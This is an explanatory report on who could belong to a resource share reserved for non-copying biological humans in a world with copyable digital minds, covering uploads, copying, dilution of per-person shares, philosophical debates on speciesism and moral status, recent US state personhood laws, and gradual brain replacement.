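# Who would count as a member of a resource share reserved for non-copying biological humans

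## What is a reserved human share, and why does it need a membership rule?

A reserved human share is a part of a society's resources that stays with humans however many digital minds come to exist. Human populations grow over generations, while software multiplies as fast as someone can supply computers to run it, so giving every mind an equal portion could end up giving nearly everything to minds that are not human. Reserving a share for humans would prevent that, but it requires a membership rule, and the technology that creates the problem also makes it harder to decide who qualifies. A person might move onto a computer, rebuild much of their brain, run as a hundred copies, or have children long after the society divided its resources.

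The protected class is everyone with a right to draw on the reserve. The membership rule determines who enters and leaves the class and how its members are counted. Hardly anyone has written about such a rule directly. The main sources are a few pages by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who worked together at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and some online debate in 2026.

### Digital minds, uploads and copies

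A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might design one from scratch, or they might create an upload by scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a program. An upload is destructive if the scan destroys the brain, leaving nothing else of the person, and non-destructive if the person survives, in which case two beings remember the same life. A copy is another running instance of an existing mind, identical to it at the start.

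Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans because they can be copied. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that anyone with the hardware can reproduce software exactly and quickly. An operator can immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a fully formed one, whereas a human takes nine months to gestate and many more years to grow up. A digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. Hardware limits this growth, but the minds may be able to pay for more hardware themselves, since firms can keep building computers as long as the minds running on them earn back the cost.

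Suppose a single digital mind is copied, the number of minds doubles every ten minutes, and there are always enough computers to run them. After forty doublings, which would take less than seven hours, there would be about 1.1 trillion minds. That many computers don't exist, so in practice growth would be limited by how fast they could be built.

Whether a digital mind has any claim to resources depends on whether it matters morally, which many people tie to consciousness. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They say it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree. They present these views tentatively and do not fully endorse them.

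Dates are just as uncertain. In 2020 Shulman and Bostrom thought digital minds might become practical in the foreseeable future, and acknowledged that a very limited sort might already exist. More recent work gives dates for AI capability. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in July 2026 as a recommendation, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AIs become numerous early even on that slower path. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* a 2030s in which millions to billions of AIs work at the level of top human geniuses. The scenario does not forecast consciousness, or brain scanning good enough for uploads, but it suggests that if AI systems turn out to have claims, the claimants could be about as numerous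 as humans within roughly a decade.

### What an equal split does

Suppose 8 billion humans live beside 792 billion digital minds, and the society divides its resources equally among them all. The humans together receive 8/800, or 1%. With H humans and D digital minds, the human portion is H/(H + D). For 8 billion humans, it falls to a half when there are 8 billion digital minds and to a tenth when there are 72 billion. The digital population would grow from 8 billion to 792 billion in fewer than seven doublings.

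A small percentage need not mean poverty. If total output has grown more than a hundredfold, 1% of the new total exceeds everything humans had before. But nothing holds the percentage at 1%. Shulman and Bostrom describe a world in which digital minds multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them, with natural resources as the bottleneck. A wage that low may not keep a human alive. Humans would then depend on transfer payments just when the number of claimants was rising fastest.

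Shulman and Bostrom's example is a universal basic income, a tax-funded payment to everyone that many people propose as a remedy for unemployment from AI. If digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as biological humans, an equal payment shrinks as they multiply. It would fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs. That gap may be very large. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy for one month of a human life could sustain ten digital minds for a year. In that case, a payment that covers a digital mind for a month would cover a human for about six hours.

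Humans would fare even worse if payments were based on benefit instead of being equal, because the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Humans also could not rely on their votes, because under ordinary democratic rules an enormous digital majority would control both the transfer payments and the system of property rights.

Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this outcome would require unequal treatment in favour of humans, limits on digital reproduction, or some of each. In their 2023 paper, they add that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". A reserved human share is a form of unequal treatment that leaves digital minds free to multiply within their own portion. It is in tension with a principle they take seriously in both papers, that two minds alike in function and experience have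 the same moral status whatever they run on.

### Proposals for a human share

The reserve might not have to be large. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to "super-beneficiaries", and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Super-beneficiaries are beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, as Shulman and Bostrom expect many digital minds to do. Someone who cares only about total well-being should find the compromise about 99.99% as good as the best option. They suggest that an ordinary human may find it at least 90% as desirable as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the total many orders of magnitude larger than it is today.

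The 0.01% share would matter only if there were more than 9,999 digital minds for each human, or about 80 trillion in all. Below that number, an equal split among all minds would already give humans more than 0.01%.

The 90% figure also rests on the assumption that human wants level off. The 2026 essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* questions this, arguing that luxuries lose their appeal as people accumulate them but years of life may not. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and could support roughly a thousand times as many years of experience. If that is right, people would go on caring about the size of their share however rich they became, and each newcomer to the protected class would leave existing members with less of something they value. This fall in each member's share as membership grows is called dilution.

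The 2023 paper turns from percentages to minimum levels. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" paths of development. They suggest, with less confidence, that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them. Less confidently again, they propose that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution. If 8 billion people divided each amount equally, the figures would compare like this:

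| Proposal | Part of the total for humans | Per person, in quadrillionths of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise policy (Shulman and Bostrom) | 0.01% | 12.5 |
| Floor for "everybody" (Bostrom and Shulman) | 0.0008% | 1 |
| Floor for "incumbent humanity" (Bostrom and Shulman) | 10% | 12,500 |

Even one quadrillionth would give each person about two million stars, assuming about 20 billion galaxies within humanity's reach and 100 billion stars per galaxy. *If stars were given out today* uses this estimate of reachable galaxies and credits it to the philosopher Toby Ord.

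Neither paper defines the people it provides for, and the definition could change the results. The three policies distinguish humans from super-beneficiaries, but an upload could be both. Bostrom and Shulman think a person can survive as an emulation, much like waking from a coma, and they also expect uploading to speed up a person's thinking by orders of magnitude. Such a person might draw on the 0.01%, the 99.99% or both.

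"Everybody" raises a harder problem, because at most one quadrillion beings can each have a guaranteed minimum of one quadrillionth. If the word includes digital minds, a digital population that began at 8 billion would pass that limit after seventeen doublings, and the guarantee would fail for everyone.

"Incumbent humanity" seems to mean the people alive at some moment, but the paper doesn't specify which moment. It also leaves open whether someone who accepts the offer of a posthuman path remains an incumbent. Bostrom and Shulman think past generations may also belong in "humanity" as equal beneficiaries, because one can arguably benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or even building replicas of them. The dead far outnumber the living, so equal treatment would leave people now alive with a small part of the reserve.

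The AI Futures Project's scenario goes further into how ownership would work, with an epilogue and a supplement on space governance that cover who gets how many galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team left this out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes the design as distributing claims on space resources broadly and then letting holders sell them, for instance for assets on Earth. The supplement also raises the options of a waiting period before anyone can sell and a staged release of resources.

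The essay argues for forbidding all sales, because the rich would buy up other people's galaxies and turn the wealth distribution of one decade into permanent ownership of space. It compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within ten years a few people controlled the companies.

That choice affects when the membership rule matters, though the essay does not draw the connection. If holders can sell freely, the rule matters most on the day the society issues the claims, because trading determines who owns them afterward. If nobody can sell, the shares stay with the class, and each later upload, copy or birth raises the question of who belongs.

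The "citizen's dividend" in the main scenario also depends on a head count. Astral Codex Ten reports that it rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A reader's comment beneath the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario, which says that the average human's real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, in step with world output. The footnote attributes this to the dividend and to a human population that "isn't increasing much during this period". If the 2035 fund stayed the same size while the number of recipients doubled six times, the payment would fall back to $25,000.

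One commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* thought people could easily break a staged allocation by cloning themselves or by rapidly producing offspring with the same aims. The author agreed that this was a real danger and suggested counting all clones of one entity as a single entity.

Mistakes about who is a member might be hard to correct once space settlement begins. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes up the supplement's suggestion that every probe carry a superintelligent guard to stop colonists from seizing "space resources that belong to others". The guard has to be on board because news of a seizure might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the guards' rules later, but the rules would still have to specify at launch who the owners are.

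All these plans assume that human property survives the arrival of advanced AI. Simon Lermen rejects this assumption in *On owning galaxies* (2026) and attributes it to a lack of imagination about the future.

### What a membership rule has to settle

A membership rule needs a criterion, a date and a method of counting. An answer to one leaves the others open.

The criterion is the feature that makes someone a member. It might be a living human body, descent from humans, a certain kind of mental life, or survival as the same person who once had a human body. The class in this report's title has two requirements: members must be biological, and they must not copy themselves. Under a forfeiture rule, a person who uploads or copies themselves loses the share.

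The date sets when someone must meet the criterion. A closed founding cohort includes only people alive on a fixed day, and their heirs may or may not inherit their shares. Under open descent, every qualifying descendant of a member joins at birth with their own share.

The counting method determines how many shares a list of minds receives. It matters most when the class pays each enrolled member an equal sum, called a per capita payment. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. For elections, they suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. The equivalent rule for resources, the division rule, gives a person and all their copies one share between them.

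These settings can greatly change how many shares a family has. Suppose a woman who is a member on the founding day later has a daughter. The woman then uploads destructively, and her upload makes nine copies. If members must be biological and the class closed on the founding day, the family now has no shares, unless the daughter can inherit her mother's. If members must be biological but the rule allows open descent, the daughter has one share. If uploads also qualify and every running mind counts separately, the family has eleven. The division rule would reduce that to two.

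Four kinds of people are the hardest cases for any such rule. An uploaded person may remember a member's whole life but have no human body. A heavily enhanced person keeps a body but may come, one alteration at a time, to resemble a digital mind more than other members do. Someone who makes copies of themselves can turn one claim into thousands unless the rule prevents it. Children not yet born have done nothing to lose a claim, but each new share must come either equally from all members (pooled dilution) or from the parents' own shares (parental dilution).

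## Should membership depend on biology, on mental function or on the ability to copy?

Membership could depend on any of four features. A biological rule admits anyone with a living human body. A functional rule admits any mind that works like a human one, whatever it runs on. A rule based on descent or social ties admits relatives of existing members, or beings who live and work among them. A copying rule admits anyone who cannot easily make copies of themselves, or who has promised not to.

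The four rules give the same answer for nearly everyone alive today. They give different answers for uploads, for AIs that engineers design from scratch with human-like minds and, in some versions, for infants and adults with severe cognitive disabilities. A biological clone, meaning a child grown from one member's DNA, is also a useful test because people might call it a copy. The clone is in effect an identical twin born decades later. It starts life without the original's memories and takes as long as any other child to grow up, so it is not a copy in the way that a second running upload is.

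| Test case | Living human biology | Human-like mental function | Descent or social ties | No cheap reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | In | Out on present abilities; in if potential counts | In | In |
| Adult with a severe cognitive disability | In | Out on present abilities; in if the abilities they might have had count | In | In |
| Upload of a member | Out | In | In by ties; unclear by descent | In only with a binding undertaking |
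| Designed AI with a human-like mind | Out | In | In by ties; out by descent | In only with a binding undertaking and limits on its makers |
| Biological clone of a member | In | In, once past infancy | In | In, while cloning is as slow as ordinary birth |

The biological rule is the easiest to apply, since a medical examination would settle nearly every case, but it has no obvious justification. An upload might remember fifty years as a member and still do the same job for the same employer, yet lose its membership because of what it is made of.

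The functional rule reflects what many people think, that mental abilities make a being matter. But a newborn has fewer of these abilities than some animals do, and some adults never acquire them. Bostrom and Shulman mention two philosophers whose views would include these humans. Mary Anne Warren holds that a being with a low moral status based on its own abilities can gain a higher one through its relationships, as babies and pets do. Shelly Kagan gives weight to what a being could become, which covers the baby, and to what it could easily have been, which covers the disabled adult. Neither view excludes the upload or the designed AI, which qualify on the abilities they already have. Warren's view also raises the status of pets, which a human share would presumably leave out.

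A rule based on mental function must also identify a single mind. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that even if frontier AI systems were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that their swarm-like nature makes the problem worse. The swarm objection would not apply to an AI designed to run as one continuous individual, but it suggests that "human-like" should cover how a mind is divided up as well as what it can do.

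A descent rule gives clear answers except for the upload, whose membership depends largely on whether it is the same person as the member whose brain the engineers scanned. A rule that required members to be unable to copy themselves would exclude everyone once non-destructive scans were available to all. The rule would instead have to depend on whether people copy themselves or on whether they promise not to. Infants and some disabled adults cannot make such a promise, so the rule would have to presume their consent or let a guardian give it.

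### Equal status without equal treatment

Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against unfair discrimination towards digital minds, both from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each concerns two beings with "the same functionality and the same conscious experience". Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, these beings have the same moral status if they "differ only in the substrate of their implementation", meaning the material their minds run on. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they "differ only in how they came into existence".

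The substrate principle covers a faithful upload, and the ontogeny principle covers a clone. A designed AI would usually differ from a human in both respects, so it would need both principles. Neither covers a mind that merely resembles a human one, and Shulman and Bostrom urge care in applying them to digital minds that are not exact duplicates of a human mind.

Bostrom and Shulman list Warren's and Kagan's views as possible exceptions to the substrate principle, because both let something outside a mind affect its status. These exceptions give little support to a rule that excludes uploads. Warren holds that certain mental capacities are enough by themselves for moral status. Relationships can raise the status of a being that lacks those capacities, but an upload that has them would not lose status for lack of relationships.

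A better defence of a human share is that equal status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give several grounds for treating two beings of the same status differently:

- Their interests may differ. A doctor might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient over an older one because the younger patient will benefit more.
- The person deciding may have special ties. Parents owe their own children more than they owe other children.
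- There may be a promise to keep.
- The law may have practical reasons to discriminate. If someone illegally mass-produced copies, the state might limit the copies' political power, so that nobody gained by making them.
- Different substrates make different things easy. Because digital minds are easier to copy, they may need different rules on reproduction.

Bostrom and Shulman do not apply this list to a membership rule, but it supports some membership rules better than others. Differing interests could favour either side, because a human needs far more resources to stay alive, but the same resources might give a digital mind many more years. A promise would protect whoever received it, including a person who later uploaded. The points about mass production and ease of copying justify rules against copying, but not the exclusion of an upload that has never copied itself.

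Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept a similar rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They imagine humans who could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit births, by issuing permits or by requiring parents to post a bond for the child's needs, because otherwise any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. If people would accept such limits for humans, a similar limit on digital minds need not be prejudice. A purely biological rule would pass the same test only if people accepted that a human with an artificial body could lose their income for that reason alone.

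### Loyalty to one's own species

Some philosophers think humans may favour humans without any such justification. Bernard Williams made the best-known case for this view in his lecture "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. The University of Oregon's notice of the lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, quotes his description of it. He said that critics who compare this outlook to racism are working from "a deep misconception" and are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

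Williams argues that things are always important to someone, and that the universe has no point of view from which humans could matter more than other creatures, or equally. People can therefore favour humans without believing that the universe does. The College of Charleston's teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, include its example of a burning building. Someone who hears that a human is trapped inside already has a reason to help, without asking how clever or sensitive that human is.

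Williams also imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought a human could resist them without first winning the argument, because the question would be whose side that human was on. Williams was not writing about uploads, but digital minds could make much the same case if they turned resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do.

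Peter Singer, who popularized the word "speciesism" for bias towards one's own species, takes the opposite view. He warned in The New York Review of Books against basing equality between races or sexes on equal intelligence or ability, because equality would then depend on facts that might turn out otherwise. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes him as calling equality "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". Singer holds that similar interests deserve similar consideration, whatever the species. On this view, if an upload can suffer, its suffering counts as much as a human's. But a society that weighed all interests impartially might give more to whoever gained most from it, so humans would not be guaranteed even an equal share.

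Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against several objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that Williams understates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and that Williams relies on a disputed theory on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. He also objects that species membership is arbitrary. A defender of Williams can reply that family membership is arbitrary too, and that parents may still put their own children first without thinking them objectively more important.

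That reply is dangerous because a racist could also appeal to loyalty. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like "espousing some doctrine of racial supremacy", and recall that people once used similar positions, now discredited, to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They see one relevant difference, which is that some digital minds would differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat, so treating them differently could reflect real differences in what they need. But they say this does not apply to brain emulations, which are very similar to human minds. The comparison with racism is therefore most troubling for a rule that excludes emulations.

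Social ties might be a less suspect basis for loyalty. Most states give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and Shulman and Bostrom consider a principle that would allow this by letting people favour those who belong more closely to their communities. They point out that it would not exclude digital minds working as administrators, advisers or personal assistants, since people may have closer ties to those AIs than to human strangers on the other side of the globe. A reserve for all 8 billion humans cannot rest on social closeness, because nearly all of them are strangers to one another.

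In a Philosophy Bites (2015) interview, Kagan disputes Singer's attack on speciesism, and *Science and Speciesism* counts him with Williams among the few ethicists who have defended some version of it. He objects partly that Singer also has to rely on intuition when he says that the capacity to suffer matters and species does not, so an intuition that species matters is not a prejudice simply because Singer lacks it. But Kagan suspects that most people really care about personhood rather than species, meaning roughly the rationality and self-awareness of a typical adult human. An intelligent alien or an upload would also have it. His view can put people ahead of animals, but it gives humans no priority over digital people.

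Williams's argument is the strongest of these for having a human share, since it explains why humans could refuse to hand everything to more efficient minds. It is less useful for deciding who is human. If that depends on whose side someone is on, a member who uploads may say they are still on the side of their family and friends.

### What the reserve is for

A society could choose its criterion based on the reserve's purpose. If the aim is to stop people from multiplying claims by copying, biology is only an imperfect proxy. A biological test would exclude an upload that has run as a single instance for a century, but admit a human who can use a reactor to produce many babies.

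A proxy can still be worth using when the real test is hard to carry out. Most countries set a minimum voting age instead of examining each citizen's maturity. Checking that someone has a human body is easy, whereas checking that no copy of an upload exists could mean searching every computer able to run one. A thief might also copy an upload that had kept its promise not to copy itself. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with digital minds will need to be able to monitor privately owned computers in any case. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. If such inspections worked, the practical case for using biology as a proxy would be much weaker.

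A promise not to copy would also fail to protect members' shares from being diluted by newly designed minds. Suppose a firm designed 8 billion different minds, each bound never to copy itself. If all of them joined a class of 8 billion humans, every member's share would fall by half. Claudio Zucca describes a similar problem in liability law, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). When AI entities cost almost nothing to create, their owners can split one business among many of them, and a minimum capital requirement for each entity becomes ineffective.

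To prevent inflation in the number of claimants, a rule would therefore have to cover anyone who creates them easily, whether by copying or by design. It would have to take into account how a being came into existence. The ontogeny principle does not forbid this, because it concerns moral status, not shares. But the rule would disadvantage a designed mind for something its maker did, and it would be fairer to place the burden on the makers.

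Biology matters directly if the share is meant to protect a vulnerable form of life. Humans cannot cut their needs to match those of digital minds, so they could starve on wages that would keep digital minds running comfortably. An upload avoids this danger but faces others, such as deletion or theft.

Shulman and Bostrom compare such protection to the support that societies already give to minorities who are expensive to look after, such as old people, disabled people, white rhinos and Britain's royals. The comparison makes special support look ordinary. But disabled people qualify by need, rhinos by species and most royals by descent, so it does not favour one criterion over another.

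Vulnerability can justify a guaranteed income, and perhaps land and clean air, but it cannot easily justify giving humans 10% of all accessible resources, because people with billions of stars each would be in no danger of starving. A share that large needs some further justification, such as loyalty, an earlier promise or a compromise between moral views.

A class restricted to non-copying biological humans combines requirements that serve different purposes. If the aim is to stop copying from inflating the number of members, requiring a human body unnecessarily excludes uploads that don't copy themselves. The ban on copying seems out of place if the aim is to protect the vulnerable, since a human who has made a digital copy still needs food.

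### How recent laws define a human

No American state has written a membership rule for a reserved share, but several have tried to distinguish humans from AI in law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to ban AI personhood in twelve states since 2022 and four resulting laws, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) treats North Dakota differently because legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

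Idaho's 2022 personhood bill shows how easily a definition can go wrong. Liebman recounts that the first draft denied personhood to "animals", a category that includes humans. Within a week the sponsor offered a version that said "nonhuman animals" and added a clause protecting corporations. The law that passed, the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022), lists AI among the things that cannot be persons but does not define "human".

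Several later bills have a similar gap, because they don't explain what makes a person "natural", which is what an upload would dispute. The Ohio Legislature's House Bill 469 defines a person as a natural person or any entity with legal personhood under state law, and then excludes AI systems. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2025) and the Missouri Senate's *SB 859* (2026) use nearly the same definition. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that when the Ohio sponsor was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. Republicans sponsored the Idaho and Utah laws, but James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports a similar proposal from a Democrat.

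The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens" and bars courts, legislators and agencies from recognizing AI as a legal person. An infant, a disabled adult and a clone would all meet this definition, but a designed AI would not. The status of an uploaded human mind is uncertain, because the chapter does not define artificial intelligence and biologists classify organisms into species, not programs. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), from a group that seeks legal rights for animals, attacked the law as vague and unconstitutional.

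The Tennessee General Assembly came closest to settling this question but did not follow through. As filed in February 2025, its *Senate Bill 837* defined both "human being" and "natural person" as an individual living member of Homo sapiens. It excluded software, hardware and "any type of machine" from "natural person", which would have excluded every upload. "Human being" also expressly included the unborn from fertilization onward, while "natural person" did not mention them. A fund that paid every human being under that definition might owe a share to each frozen embryo in a fertility clinic. The wording of other laws could raise the same question in Utah. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that state policy there gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as people already born.

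Legilist's *SB 837* records that in April 2026 the Tennessee Senate replaced all of this with a single statement that "person" does not include AI, software, hardware or machines. The bill became law that month. According to LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837*, "person" still includes corporations, so a reserve open to every legal person in Tennessee would admit companies, including any run by AI systems. A share for humans would need the narrower term "natural person", but the Senate dropped the bill's new definition of that term.

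These laws also go further than a reserved share requires. They deny AI every right that depends on legal personhood, whereas a membership rule only has to decide who draws on one fund. AI Frontiers also warns about copying, since a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" with votes, but it favors narrow bans, such as one on AI voting, over a ban on any legal status. A legislature could likewise keep digital minds out of the human fund while leaving open whether they may own property, make contracts or receive support from elsewhere.

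## Can enhancement take a person out of the class?

Enhancements range from pills to artificial brains, and how easily someone can undo them matters for a membership rule. Drugs wear off and surgeons can often remove an implant, so a society that expelled people for either would later have to decide whether to readmit them. A heritable genetic change passes to children who had no say in it. Replacing brain tissue with devices is permanent, and repeated replacements could eventually leave a person with no biological brain. This is the clearest way enhancement could take someone out of a class of biological humans, but it is hard to say at what point they would leave it.

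### What implants and embryo editing can do now

The brain implants in current trials are for people with serious impairments. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of controlling a computer or robotic arm by thought and of decoding words from thought, as well as a planned vision study. Paradromics, another implant company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used the device to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a patient with ALS, a form of the same disease, who used an implant at home for two years without researchers and works full time.

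The safety evidence is more limited than these successes suggest. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds that studies are small, sometimes share participants and lack complete long-term follow-up. These devices record from the brain or stimulate it, but do not replace it.

In June 2026, news outlets reported that scientists at Columbia University had edited human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* (Moran) reports that the method avoided the chromosome damage that conventional CRISPR editing causes when it cuts both strands. *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* (Gefen, 2026) adds that nobody intended the embryos for pregnancy. Children with edited genomes already exist, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins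 in 2018.

Gene editing in patients after birth is further along. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) mentions a baby whom doctors cured of a potentially lethal disorder in 2025 with customized base-editing molecules. But patients who receive gene-editing treatments may still pass the original mutation to their children, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. Editing an embryo could also spare later generations the mutation, which is why it raises a question about their membership.

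### Replacing a brain 1% at a time

Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a member's original brain tissue each year with devices that do the same work. Neither she nor her family notices a difference from one year to the next. After a century, her brain has no biological tissue left. If she loses her membership in year 63, she can object that she has barely changed since year 62, when everyone agreed that she belonged.

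*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a faster version. Tens of billions of tiny robots are injected and travel to the brain, where each takes over the function of one neuron, and the person behaves as before. In a variation, the robots only pass signals along, while software on an external computer simulates the missing neurons and their connections. As neighbouring neurons are moved into the software, the robots have fewer signals to pass along, until the whole brain runs on the computer. By then the member has become an upload, although there was no single moment when she was uploaded.

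A legislature could deal with this by setting a fixed threshold, for example by expelling anyone whose brain is more than half artificial. People could then plan ahead, but the law would have to specify whether it means half the neurons, half the mass or half of something else. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 80% of a human's neurons but only about a tenth of the brain's mass. Someone with an artificial cerebellum would be expelled if the law counted neurons but not if it measured mass. A threshold would also let the woman keep her full share after her fiftieth operation and then take all of it away after her fifty-first. Reducing the share by 1% for each 1% of the brain that is artificial would avoid the sudden loss, but a person whose brain is 40% artificial doesn't need 40% less food.

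A continuity rule would instead keep anyone whom a series of small changes connects to an earlier member. Nobody would have to choose the year in which a person left the class. The rule also suits a share that rests on a promise, because the person who received the promise is arguably still there. But it would admit people with wholly artificial brains, including brains that run as software somewhere else, so the class would no longer be one of biological humans.

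A continuity rule could also favor people who replace their brains gradually. Two members could end up with identical artificial brains, one through gradual replacement and the other through a destructive scan. Many people think only the first would survive, but *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) rejects that view. If the paper is right, a rule that kept the first member and expelled the second would treat them differently only because of the method they used.

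Enhancement may also break continuity in a way that nobody can see. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defend integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure and not just on what it computes. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* concludes that, on their view, a person's consciousness would gradually fade during digital replacement while their behaviour stayed the same. Someone who was no longer conscious might then keep receiving a share, and no interview would reveal the change.

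The other option is to test whether anyone can now copy the person. This test comes closest to measuring what threatens the other members, and its result depends more on engineering than on how much of the brain is artificial. A wholly artificial brain might be as hard to copy as a natural one if nobody could read the state of its devices. Someone with 60% of their brain in software could have that part backed up, but the backup would lack the other 40% and might not amount to a person. Members could also become copyable without surgery, perhaps thousands at once, if a manufacturer added a backup function in a routine update.

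Expelling them for an update would be unreasonable. As with brain scans, the rule should instead rely on a promise not to copy, and it could also require members to lock their devices. Applied this way, the copying test is the best of the three if the reserve exists to stop claims from multiplying, and it makes the woman's percentage irrelevant. A society that wants the class to be biological for its own sake will need a threshold, which will be partly arbitrary.

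### Could enhanced people have a higher moral status?

Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether enhanced people could come to matter more than everyone else. Allen Buchanan doubted it in a 2009 paper. He treats personhood as a threshold that someone reaches by being able to reason about what to do, or to hold others accountable and be held accountable. People differ greatly in these abilities but have equal status. Improving someone's abilities would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

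Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that a threshold can be weak, so that moderate differences above it don't matter but very large ones do. He compares this to a language school, where students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability but one who improves enough moves to the advanced class. Rocks, sheep and persons already have three different statuses, and Agar thinks the series is unlikely to stop with us because there is no limit to how much reasoning could improve. He calls beings with a fourth, higher status "post-persons".

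Buchanan objects that nobody can describe what would earn this status. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to, because really understanding the criteria would take abilities we lack. He would defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones. But the enhanced beings would be judging their own status, and Agar concedes that his inference from existing statuses rests on little evidence. The argument makes post-persons conceivable without making them very likely.

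According to Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, the philosopher Stan Husi objects to thresholds like Buchanan's because he finds it implausible that losing a little of the relevant ability at the threshold makes an enormous difference while gaining any amount above it makes none. The same objection applies to a membership threshold at half a brain, although a legislature, unlike a moral theory, can defend an arbitrary line as convenient.

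Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons even if they always behaved morally, because morality might permit them to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit. Humans experiment on rhesus monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, and would offer monkeys the resulting treatments only after every human patient had received adequate care. Post-persons might likewise help ordinary people only after meeting their own needs.

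In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) accepts that post-persons may be possible but disputes that making them must be wrong. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us as morality requires, yet he bases his prediction on humans' treatment of animals, which is often bad. Douglas adds that the lives of post-persons might be valuable enough to outweigh the harm to others. Existing people who were enhanced and kept their identities would also benefit. This last point is the most relevant to a protected class, because the post-person might have been a member for decades.

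Gray argues that radical enhancement would lower a person's status. He thinks status should depend on vulnerability, and he expects enhanced people to gain direct control over their mental states, perhaps by choosing a calm mood from a menu. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom 2005) responds to critics who fear that enhancement would debase us. It argues for a concept of dignity inclusive enough to cover many possible posthumans, and does not rank them against unenhanced humans.

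### Higher status without membership

Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right, whereas membership gives someone a claim on a particular fund. An enhanced person could count for more than an ordinary human and still have no claim on a reserve for ordinary humans, just as a peer who sits in Britain's House of Lords outranks a commoner but cannot vote in a general election.

None of these philosophers discusses such a reserve, but their arguments could bear on who should draw on it. If Agar is right that the needs of post-persons would come first, ordinary members would have a strong reason to keep them out, since a shared fund might have to pay them before anyone else. Gray thinks enhanced people would need less protection. Buchanan worries mainly about cooperation among people of equal status. Gray reports that Buchanan compares the enhanced to bridge players who leave out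 people who can only play Go Fish, a simple children's card game. If most work came to suit only enhanced people, unenhanced people would need the reserve most.

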